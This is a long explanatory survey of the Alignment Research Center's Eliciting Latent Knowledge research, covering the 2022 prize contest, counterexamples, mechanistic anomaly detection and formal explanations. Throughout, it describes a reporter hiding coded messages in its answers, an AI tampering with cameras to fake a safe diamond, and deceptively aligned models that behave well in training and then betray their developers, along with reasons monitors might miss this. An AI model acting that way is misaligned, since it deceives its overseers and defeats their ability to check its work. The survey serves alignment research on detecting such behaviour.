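Entries to the 2022 contest also proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, since honest answers should contain useful information. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting it to short, consistent answers makes this harder. It might still pass information through details that the evidence leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. This counterexample is weaker than the one about wording because it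 requires enough such details to exist, which ARC regarded as a substantial extra assumption.

### What the authors claimed

The report argued that each of these strategies could fail in some possible world, and that ELK was therefore unsolved in the worst case. It did not show any of them failing in an experiment, and it acknowledged that the problems it studied might arise only with very capable AI, or never. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* likewise claimed only that later proposals relying on extra sensors could fail, and did not estimate the probability of failure.

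The report treats ELK as possibly solvable. Christiano put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The authors first thought the hard part was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator. By the time they wrote the report, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

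They were also unsure how much of ELK they had addressed. They had only rough ideas for predictors that themselves train new models or plan towards goals, which the Bayes-net case leaves out, and could not say whether the part they had studied made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent. They had no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something, and relied on human judgement. This matters little while the counterexamples are as clear as a stolen diamond, but would matter more if a strategy left only debatable failures.

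### What the method can miss

The breaker has a low standard to meet. In a comment on *My research methodology*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for another algorithm. Christiano answered that he considers a story basically plausible until somebody proves otherwise.

The Alignment Research Center concedes that so strict a test may miss useful methods. With the invented figures above, the penalty on length works whenever a concept takes fewer than 2,000 bits to define, but it fails the worst-case game because some predictor might need a longer definition. If one neuron in a real network tracked whether the diamond is in the room, the definition would be very short and a simple reporter could read the answer from that neuron. Christiano and colleagues agree that such cases are relatively easy, though even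 then a researcher might pick out a neuron that tracks whether a person believes the diamond is there. The game cannot establish which kind of network developers will build, because that requires measurements on actual networks.

Christiano's defence is that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian reasoning, and that he has seen no alignment method that needs a messy model to work. A method that fails on simple reasoning would then probably fail on complicated reasoning too. This supports using simple test cases to find weaknesses, but it is a less convincing reason to discard a method. The report says that messiness could change when a problem appears. For example, a method that copes with a tidy Bayes net of up to 10⁹ parameters might cope with a realistic network of up to 10¹². That thousandfold difference could matter a great deal to a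 developer.

If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. They recommend penalties on length, time and dependence on late parts of the computation, among others, though they had found a counterexample to each of these three. They thought this approach could significantly improve safety, but expected it to fail with large models that do their own optimisation.

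In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he recommended doing theoretical and empirical work at the same time. Even a method that survived on paper would need far more practical work than theoretical work.

The approach that Christiano and colleagues found most exciting in 2021 was to examine the reasons a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers would be consistent because the predictor's own variables are, while a simulator's would be consistent because it searches for a story that people find coherent. They had no clear counterexample to this approach, but it was too vague to test properly. They could not yet say what a reason was or how an algorithm would use one, and ARC's later work on formal explanations takes up these questions.

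## The 2022 prize contest and the first published responses

A few weeks after the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the ELK report, its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. A proposal could win without solving ELK, as long as ARC had to specify something new about the test case to break it.

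### Rules and results

Any entry that met this standard earned at least $5,000. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to refute. Intermediate prizes went to promising ideas that ARC already knew and to entries that included new counterexamples. ARC listed situations a proposal had to handle, such as a theft after which the camera and actuators are connected only to a convincing simulation, so that no further test reveals anything wrong. The standard could also rise during the contest, because later entries had to answer any counterexample that ARC posted in the comments.

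ARC advised entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and that they would probably need a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure. ARC was the only judge, awarded prizes at its own discretion, and admitted that the rules were not fully precise.

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. It first set the deadline for the end of January 2022 and later moved it to February 15. ARC also paid $11,000 to four people, among them David Dalrymple and Ramana Kumar, for proposals they had made before the contest.

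The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, which closed on January 14, and divided $70,000 among eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He had never worked through a machine learning textbook, and he estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 prize. ARC found several tricks and counterexamples that were new to it, but said that most entries explored approaches it had already considered and that it had underestimated how much they would converge.

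The proposals may have converged because there are few natural ideas to find, or because the entrants started from the same long report and the same list of counterexamples. Entrants had about six weeks, so the fact that none of the 197 proposals solved the worst case is weaker evidence of impossibility than one would expect from the number of proposals.

### One idea from proposal to failure

Some entrants proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. ARC explained the idea with a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. His first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. A camera that takes 300 pictures a second will always catch the ninth attempt, which takes 3.9 milliseconds, but can miss the tenth, which takes 2.0.

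The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator gives almost the same answer for both, that the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine cases but safe in the tenth, because a viewer of the tenth video sees nothing odd. A penalty on sudden changes in the answers would therefore seem to fall on the simulator.

To apply the penalty, the developers need to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed, but ARC gave a counterexample. A predictor might describe the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" reverses a fact but barely changes the stored text. The honest reporter would then be penalized because its answers changed sharply while the internal state barely changed.

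The builder can reply by making the predictor learn a smoother representation, such as one whose state changes smoothly over time. But a tiny change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later, so the world is not smooth either. ARC said it had found no definition of continuity under which the direct translator was smoother than the simulator. It did not claim that real networks store facts as sentences, and a developer could test whether they do.

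### The other families of proposals

Other entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly larger than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalize the difference between each reporter and the next, not the total length of the final reporter. In the earlier invented example, the honest reporter for a large predictor needs 3,000,000 bits and the simulator needs 1,000,000. If the developers reach the honest reporter in 50 steps of 60,000 bits, switching to the simulator is not worthwhile at any step. ARC compared this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

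The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking cells and later also track moving objects, averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one very little weight at first. The forecasts change smoothly, but the honest reporter needs a complete translation of the new method as soon as it appears. If that translation is longer than the simulator, training adds the simulator for the new method instead, and the reporter is honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

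Another proposal was to use a new model to compress the predictor's internal state into a summary detailed enough for answering questions but not for reconstructing the video. A reporter that read only the summary could not work out what a viewer would see, and so could not easily simulate the viewer. ARC replied that the compressor itself might simulate the viewer, by working out which worlds a person would think possible and storing a compact code for them. ARC was unsure whether any real system could do that much computation, and called it a further pessimistic assumption.

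Entrants also suggested experiments in which researchers would change the predictor's internal state just enough for the reporter to give a different answer, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. In the counterexample, the reporter reads one fixed part of the computation. It treats any change there as a coded instruction and answers as if it were a person who believed the altered fact. This reporter needs a smaller change than an honest one would, so the procedure selects it.

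| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to convert into predictors of human behaviour | The simulator must contain a model of people | The reporter contains a scrambled model of people that nobody can easily adapt |
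| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's variables | The simulator needs the whole video | Sometimes fewer variables settle what people will believe than settle what is true |
| Let the predictor hand work to an AI that reasons in human concepts | An honest description gets useful work in return | The predictor describes an imaginary computer running the calculation it wants done |
| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Honest reporters agree on the truth | Simulators agree with each other too, and there may be no honest reporter among them |

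Many of these counterexamples, like those in the ELK report, assume that simulating a person is easier than translating what the predictor knows. The contest could not test this assumption because entrants did not have to run experiments.

### How reliable the judging was

ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and "no doubt" made plenty of mistakes, which it did not plan to correct. One entrant, who posted as P., publicly challenged the result.

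P. wanted to train the reporter backwards. A normal reporter takes the predictor's internal state z and a question Q, and returns an answer A. P.'s model would take a question and an answer, and say how likely each internal state is. To answer a question, one tries every possible answer and picks the one with the highest

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

P. argued that this favours honesty because the dishonest version of the model receives a larger penalty for computation. Given "the diamond is on the pedestal", the honest version only has to generate the representation of a diamond, while the dishonest version has to work out every situation a person would describe that way, including a picture held in front of the camera.

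P. complained that ARC had grouped this idea under a counterexample that did not apply to it. ARC's representative replied that the idea belonged to a different group, then conceded that they might have misunderstood it, and later that the whole discussion had been about another of P.'s submissions. In a new counterexample, the model could assume that people's answers are right until it generates signs of hidden tampering, then drop the assumption, so that a stolen diamond would no longer count against the answer "yes". ARC's representative thought this counterexample would probably work, but said that it had not yet been described formally and that the proposal was somewhat harder to break than a known related one. P. objected that dropping the assumption brings no advantage on correctly labelled data, but later withdrew the objection.

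P.'s entry, which received an honourable mention, turned out to need a counterexample that ARC had not written down. The prizes are therefore only a rough guide to which ideas were best, though needing a new counterexample does not make P.'s method a solution.

In another comment under the results, Xu said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" without revealing anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the entire problem in the worst case at "maybe 1/3rd". A reader thought that insisting on the worst case excluded the most promising directions, because several models always fit the training data and choosing between them requires a structural assumption, which a method that must work for every model cannot make.

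### An explanation for general readers

Scott Alexander introduced the problem to a wider public in July 2022 with *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He began with language models. If you ask what happens when you break a mirror, a small model might say that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one might say that you get seven years of bad luck, even though it might call this a superstition if asked directly. The advanced model is continuing the text the way such text usually continues. Marking its answers right or wrong does not fix this, for the same reason that easy questions do not single out the honest reporter.

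The example clearly shows the gap between knowing and telling, but it leaves out the hard part of ELK because anyone can check whether the mirror answer is right.

Alexander explained the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors by comparing the reporter to a Chinese translator whom you suspect of making things up. You play the translator a recording in Japanese or Klingon, and a fluent translation shows that the translator is a fraud. ARC's counterexample corresponds to a fraud who knows about the test and pretends to be baffled by anything but the expected recording. Alexander warned his readers that many of ARC's objections would seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and noted that ARC admitted this.

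### The charge that ELK misses the hard part

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed several research plans, including ELK, and argued that they neglected what he called the sharp left turn, a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not.

He gave two reasons why a reporter would not help at that point. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technological knowledge accumulated in culture rather than genes, so further training might not easily correct them. Second, the system's concepts might quickly become unreadable. He imagined scientists who scan mammal brains throughout evolution and learn to decode vision, but find their tools of little use once one species invents abstract mathematics. A reporter that kept up would itself need to be very capable, and somebody would then have to keep it honest through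 the same sudden change.

Christiano replied in the comments that he often thought about abilities that arise outside gradient descent, for example when a model searches for hypotheses internally. He took the point about unreadable concepts to mean only that ELK might be unsolvable, or else to be the gradient descent point again, and he found the discussion too vague to help. He granted that Soares could reasonably say the same of ARC's hopes. He also said that existing strategies fail in more basic and concrete ways, and that nobody had shown him one that overcame those difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

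The two men disagreed about which difficulty to study first. Soares's point about gradient descent is relevant to a problem the ELK report left open, since the report contains only rough ideas for handling predictors that themselves train new models. In his other point, he assumes that a reporter cannot follow a change in concepts, but ARC was trying to find out whether it could.

### Can a method know when to stop?

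Alex Flint and his co-authors replied to ARC's request for feedback with *Implications of automated ontology identification*. They supposed that somebody had solved ELK and asked what would follow. Their imagined method takes a predictor and people's answers to a set of easy cases, and returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter is conservative, which means that it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". It is also helpful, which means that it says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. They then used the method repeatedly:

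1. Start with easy cases that people answer perfectly.
2. Run the method, and get a reporter that correctly says "yes" in at least one new case.
3. Add the new cases to the easy set. All the labels are still correct, because a conservative reporter is never wrong when it says "yes".
4. Find a predictor suited to the larger set and run the method again.

If people can always find a suitable predictor, the process can continue until it has covered every case. A finite list of easy answers would then be enough to settle every question of that kind, however strange the situation.

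Flint and his co-authors thought this absurd, because people extend their concepts to new situations according to what they value. Suppose a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To treat the change as relevant to "healthy" but not to "in the vault", a method needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the easy answers contained none. Flint and his co-authors concluded that no method can have both guarantees if it has only a finite set of easy cases to learn from. They had no formal proof, and said that either half of the argument could easily be mistaken.

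One reader pointed out that a method can keep making progress without ever solving the whole problem. In one of the authors' examples, a reporter must say whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy essays are short and simple. A method could handle new cases in each round just by deleting one more blank space from the end of longer texts, and it would never reach the difficult essays. The authors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases each time.

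Others objected to the assumption of certainty, since a 1 per cent chance of introducing a wrong label in each round would leave only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 rounds without one. In the replies to *Implications of automated ontology identification*, the authors suggested training several reporters on different sensors and keeping only the cases where all of them answer "yes". A reader replied that the reporters might make the same mistakes.

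The objection most relevant to ELK concerns scope. The ELK report sets aside borderline cases, so a reporter could answer "ambiguous" when the diamond has been taken apart and reassembled, and a planner could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". The authors replied that a reporter has to recognise where the unclear cases begin, and that the dog example shows how much this depends on people's values. Another reader thought the easy cases might already cover many situations where the answer is clear but no person can check it, and that these were ELK's main concern.

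## The argument for detecting anomalies instead of eliciting answers

By November 2022 ARC had moved almost all its work to examining the reasons for consistent answers, the idea it had found most exciting a year earlier. Christiano explained the change in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022). Under the new plan, developers check whether the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond for the same reason as it does when the diamond is known to be safe, so they don't need to train a reporter to answer whether the diamond is in the vault.

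### The same picture for a different reason

A forecast that shows a safe diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to show it from consistent angles, and it has to look like the same stone from one moment to the next. A model would hardly produce all this by accident, so something in its computation must account for it. One possible explanation is that training adjusted the model to match reality, where diamonds behave this way. Christiano calls this teleological. But the trained weights settle what the model does, whatever process produced them, so he expects there to be a mechanistic explanation too, in terms of the weights and the inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) would use it as follows:

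1. People assemble a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, π, of why the model so often forecasts that picture on the trusted set.
3. When the model forecasts the same picture for a new input, the algorithm tests whether π still accounts for it.
4. If π does not, the algorithm flags the input, and the planner rejects the plan.

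Suppose the predictor is a detailed simulation of physics. On a quiet night, the atoms of the diamond keep their arrangement, so light reflects off them in the same way in every frame of video, and π consists of these facts. In a theft, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, so the picture stays the same even though the diamond's atoms have moved.

| | Quiet night | Theft between two frames |
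|---|---|---|
| Forecast picture | A diamond | A diamond |
| Human simulator's answer | Safe | Safe |
| Why the frames match | Light reflects off one stable arrangement of atoms | The robber built a fake to look like the original |
| Does π account for the match? | Yes | No |
| Result | The plan passes | The algorithm flags the plan |

The test would also detect a more skilful robber. If he tampers with the cameras, they no longer capture light from the diamond. Even if he leaves a copy that is perfect down to the position of each atom, π fails. It relies on the arrangement surviving small disturbances, and he has caused a huge disturbance that happens to restore the arrangement. Christiano suspected that nobody could steal the diamond and leave the normal reason intact. If an action did leave it intact, he thought it plausible to define that action as not stealing.

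The main advantage is that nobody has to translate between the model's concepts and human ones, the step at which proposals fail in several of the ELK report's counterexamples. The trusted set determines what is normal, so MAD needs neither a definition of "diamond" in the predictor's terms nor labelled examples of tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes a similar argument for language models, that a detector could flag unusual behaviour without anyone understanding all of the model's reasoning or knowing in advance what triggers the behaviour.

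Christiano also hoped to use MAD against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to serve another goal. He imagines a model that wants paperclips and forecasts videos accurately in training to survive. After deployment, it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. In training, the model consistently decides to be honest, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos. During the rebellion, they vary with its strategy. If an algorithm can distinguish these two sources of variation, developers can shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. He granted that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. Mark Xu, Christiano's colleague at ARC, discussed this use of MAD on AXRP in July 2023.

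### How much of the behaviour must the explanation cover?

In the general version, f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output, such as whether it forecasts a safe diamond. On the trusted set, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x\*, MAD tries to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] arises for the same reasons that f varies on the trusted set. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may handle a strange scene in its usual way, or use an unusual process on an ordinary scene.

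A real network would probably forecast a safe diamond for many reasons, and tampering might be one of them if people had missed a few cases of it in the trusted set. Christiano therefore picks a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad cases. The algorithm flags a new forecast if some selection of the reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the network's behaviour on the trusted set but does not account for that forecast.

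An invented vault has four reasons:

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of the trusted set | Share covered without this reason | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | 90% | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| A guard cleans it and puts it back | 9.94% | 90.06% | Pass | Pass |
| A tremor shakes the vault and it settles back | 0.05% | 99.95% | Flag | Pass |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Flag | Flag |

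With ε at 0.1 per cent, the algorithm may leave out the tremor and still cover more than 99.9 per cent of the behaviour, so it raises a false alarm. Lowering ε to 0.02 per cent removes the false alarm but still catches the tampering. At 0.005 per cent, the algorithm would no longer flag the tampering either. Developers would have to choose ε without knowing exactly how much tampering their data contains.

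Christiano gives the example of a diamond that stays put for a billion different, equally common reasons, with ε at one billionth. The algorithm can then leave out any one reason, so it cannot distinguish a single innocent reason from tampering. He considered such false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could make the data cleaner and ε smaller, or ask the planner for plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do.

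### The glider problem

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the method in the Game of Life, where the physics is simple enough to calculate. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell right and one cell down every four steps. Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the rules and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive. A glider takes 100 steps to travel from A to B.

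Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1 per cent of steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but the scientists see this pattern on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces the readings. Unknown to them, the model fills a grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, and then applies the rules.

The search for an explanation starts by treating all cells as independent. Under that assumption, the estimated share of live cells falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent after one step and about 0.75 per cent after two, and A and B have no connection. The next argument adds a glider. Its five cells appear at a given place with a probability of about 0.004 per cent, its path is probably clear, and the rules then carry it past A and on to B. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004 per cent of steps, 40 times the rate expected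 from coincidence but less than half the observed rate. Christiano calls the estimate crude and says a bit more work would improve it.

To test a new case, an algorithm checks whether a glider appeared and whether its path was clear. The scientists don't need to learn what a glider is made of. If gliders cause 99.99 per cent of the correlation and another pattern, called an acorn, causes the rest, the scientists can require an explanation to cover 99.9 per cent of it. An explanation without acorns still meets that requirement, so the algorithm flags every acorn.

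The choice of reasons needs limits, however. Any new case has some detail X that is rare in the training data, such as the state of one distant cell. One can then split the explanation into "X happens and a glider travels from A to B" and "X does not happen and a glider travels from A to B". An algorithm allowed to drop the first half will flag every new input. Christiano hoped to prevent this by letting the algorithm remove only genuine parts of one explanation, like terms from a sum. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as an explanation, which is the subject of ARC's formal work.

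### Good outcomes for unusual reasons

A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. A glider from a gun is still a glider, but under the explanation above, gliders form by chance at the start, so the algorithm would flag it. The Alignment Research Center wrote that the scientists "wanted a glider detector, not an anomaly detector". Christiano accepted that a method which rejects unusual gliders would not solve ELK, although it could still be useful.

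In the vault, the same difficulty arises if the trusted set contains no attempted robberies. The AI may later stop a robber with a clever new defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the algorithm flags the defence just as it would flag a doctored camera. Vaniver, who read the post on the forum, thought that in the typical important case, people would want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

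Christiano gave three reasons to continue despite this. First, an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, for instance by using a defence too complicated for anyone to follow. Second, flagging unusual situations for people to examine may be enough to guard against deceptive alignment. Third, he saw a possible fix that uses two sensors to locate the diamond.

Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If no robber comes, or if the AI defeats one, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the diamond is not the common cause of their readings. The repaired algorithm looks for an explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement on the trusted set and for each reading separately on the new input. It flags the input if at least one such explanation doesn't account for the sensors'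 agreement on that input.

With tampering, an explanation can say that the robber altered the camera and that he altered the plate, and leave out the link between the two. With the clever defence, an explanation of either reading has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, and that fact already explains why the sensors agree on the trusted set, so the defence passes. The Alignment Research Center mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations, and Christiano wasn't sure it would work.

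The method would also draw some boundaries where people might not expect them. If it learned to recognise strawberries from trusted examples, it would accept a real one that a robot had picked, but only if the two-sensor repair worked. It would reject an atom-by-atom copy, because the copy's colour, shape and flavour occur together for an unusual reason. Christiano first considered rejecting the copy a fault, but later decided it was correct. An AI asked to move a person from one place to another should not kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination.

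### Finding explanations and telling mechanisms apart

The plan needs a definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to check whether an explanation accounts for a given forecast. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano called finding explanations the main technical risk because he had no simple argument for why it should be feasible.

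Christiano had hoped that an explanation would be smaller than the model. Explaining a behaviour of GPT-3 might then take at most 175 billion parameters, and a computer could search for the explanation while training the model. Gliders in the Game of Life show that this cannot always be true. The game's rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. It may still be possible to find such a pattern efficiently. A pattern that causes a large correlation has to turn up often when the model runs, so a random search for it should take no more computation than the model already uses. Christiano found it plausible that something like this holds generally, but he could not show it.

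If the search turned out to be infeasible, he expected most work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to meet the same obstacle. He also thought that solving the other parts would be useful in itself, because it would give researchers a precise target to search for. Practical algorithms might then find explanations in many real models even if they failed in the worst case.

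MAD also assumes that different mechanisms can be told apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption with prime numbers. The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. With a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves remainder 2, and 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8. Every prime passes for every a, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor, all divide 560, which is one less than 561.

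Suppose people could test for primes only with the Fermat test, and they asked an AI for a large prime with some further property. If that property were rare among primes and common among other numbers, the AI would probably return a Carmichael number, which is a composite number that passes the test. Similarly, an AI might predict smiling faces on camera both when people are happy and when somebody has tampered with the camera, and have no efficient way to tell the two cases apart. A planner that searched for smiling faces could then select tampering, and in a sense the AI would not know.

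Better tests for primes exist, and Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method could distinguish. But he saw only about a 20 per cent chance that a general claim that such mechanisms can always be distinguished is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It would be a striking fact about every possible computation, so a failure to find counterexamples isn't strong evidence for it. Nobody knows how to automatically turn the Fermat test into a better one, and mathematicians had no robust test until the 1970s.

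If the claim is false, the older ELK proposals fail as well, because no loss function can teach a network a distinction it has no efficient way to make. Christiano considered making sensors so robust that tampering with them would be harder than doing the job properly. He disliked relying on this, because only the balance of physical power would stop the most capable systems from tampering.

### Matolcsi's objections

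By 2025, some people who had worked on the plan also doubted it. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Matolcsi's main objection to MAD was false alarms.

Matolcsi imagined a robber sending a swarm of nanobots, tiny machines that the trusted set doesn't include, to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. He found it hard to believe that any boundary would class this defence as normal and a doctored camera as anomalous. ARC's researchers agreed that such cases would cause false alarms if MAD relied only on a set of examples, but they disagreed about how many. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others expected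 one only for much stranger events. He was not sure the disagreement had a definite meaning, because nobody had a working algorithm or an idea of what one would look like.

False alarms could far outnumber real ones because tampering may be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 1,000 uses a new but honest method and one in a million involves tampering. A detector that flags both raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Developers can reduce false alarms by broadening the trusted set, but only with cases that people can verify. *MAD Agenda*, an undated page by another researcher, raises the same worry and the question of what people should do after an alarm if they depend on the AI for something important.

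To distinguish unusual but honest behaviour from deception, ARC later relied on how easily a deception fails when part of it is removed. If the AI protects the diamond honestly, deleting half of its actions may let the robber succeed, but the cameras will agree that the diamond is gone. If the AI tampers with two cameras, deleting half of that work leaves one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. If a predictor forecasts such a contradiction for any subset of the actions, that would reveal the tampering.

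Matolcsi thought this idea was clever and might be useful in some cases, but he saw several problems. With 20 actions there are more than a million subsets to try, though he expected a good search could deal with this. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half-finished hiring might produce no contradiction. An honest AI might also have to defend the cameras against a robber who tampers with them. With half of its defence missing, one camera would show the truth and another the robber's fake, and the test would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi also could not see how formal explanations would help with the deletions. If one deletes "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest defence, it is unclear whether the forecast should still make sense.

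He was no more hopeful about a simpler version of MAD that avoids the question of what is normal. In this version, a slow, trusted model defines the correct answer, and the detector has to flag cases where a fast model departs from it. He gave the example of a strong chess network and an exhaustive search of every line of play. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal activity to steps in the search.

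Matolcsi also doubted that anomaly detection would catch deceptive alignment. A model that behaves well to gain power later, and then betrays its developers to gain power, has in one sense acted for the same reason throughout. A narrow definition of the usual reason would cause constant false alarms, and a broad one could miss the betrayal. Christiano tried to draw the line by distinguishing varying beliefs from varying strategy, but this doesn't settle how much a strategy may change before the reason counts as new.

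In the comments under Matolcsi's posts, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most. They offered no remedy, but argued that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even without MAD. They saw MAD as a proof of concept that ARC could revise. Matolcsi replied that even this smaller goal would have to deal with empirical regularities, the facts that a model can learn only from data. After thinking it over, the researcher agreed that any realistic use of the framework in alignment would have to deal with them.

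Christiano answered in 2026, after returning to ARC. Matolcsi had worried that an explanation might accept "the model behaves nicely" as a fact about the data, which would hide deception. Christiano said ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from the computation and to learn only simple facts from data, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. He agreed with Matolcsi about an AI that hires people or builds another AI, and said ARC's work would not guarantee that such further systems are safe. These replies make the search for explanations more definite but don't address the nanobots.

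### Its place in ARC's plan in 2026

In *A Mike's-Eye View*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as optional. He writes that nobody has turned the hope for MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues still think MAD is possible, but ARC has mostly set it aside to work on why models achieve a low loss at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment, so ARC has kept the purpose behind MAD.

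The rest of the plan would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe and then train the model to make that estimate small. This requires a mathematically defined score for good and bad outcomes. If the score depends on what the cameras show, a model that tampers with them would again get a perfect score. Winer says that ARC has recently spent very little time on what its systems should be aligned to, and describes the difference between making the world good and making a user think it is good as a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to deal with. MAD was meant to detect that difference without a definition of "good", so if it never works, the plan will need a definition from another source.

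## Formal work on heuristic explanations

The plan to detect anomalies by their causes needs a definition of an explanation that a computer can use. ARC looked for one in mathematics, where people often confidently estimate a quantity long before anyone can prove anything about it. They estimate its value by assuming that no hidden pattern affects it, and revise the estimate when they find one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked for exact rules for this kind of reasoning, like the existing rules for checking proofs.

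### A default guess and its corrections

The reasoning needs a default for combining two uncertain quantities, X and Y. If E[X] stands for the average value of X, the exact formula for the average of a product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The last term, the covariance, measures how much X and Y tend to be high or low together. The presumption of independence is to treat it as zero until someone gives a reason for another value.

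Christiano and his co-authors use a small circuit of logic gates for which this default gives 30/64, but the true value is 2/8. The following circuit gives the same two values. Its inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

- P is 1 when a and c differ.
- Q is 1 when at least one of a and b is 1.
- R is 1 when at least one of b and c is 1.
- U is 1 when P and Q are both 1, and V is 1 when P and R are both 1.
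- The output is 1 when exactly one of U and V is 1.

P is 1 half the time, and Q and R are each 1 three quarters of the time, so U and V each have a 3/8 chance of being 1. The chance that exactly one of them is 1 equals 3/8 + 3/8, minus twice the chance that both are 1. The default assumption is that U and V are independent, which gives an estimate of 3/8 × 3/8 for the chance that both are 1. Each further fact about the circuit changes that estimate.

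| What the estimate takes into account | Chance that U and V are both 1 | Chance that the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9/64 | 30/64 (47%) |
| U and V both depend on P | 18/64 | 12/64 (19%) |
| Q and R both depend on b | 20/64 | 8/64 (13%) |
| If P is 1, a and c cannot both be 1 | 16/64 | 16/64 (25%) |

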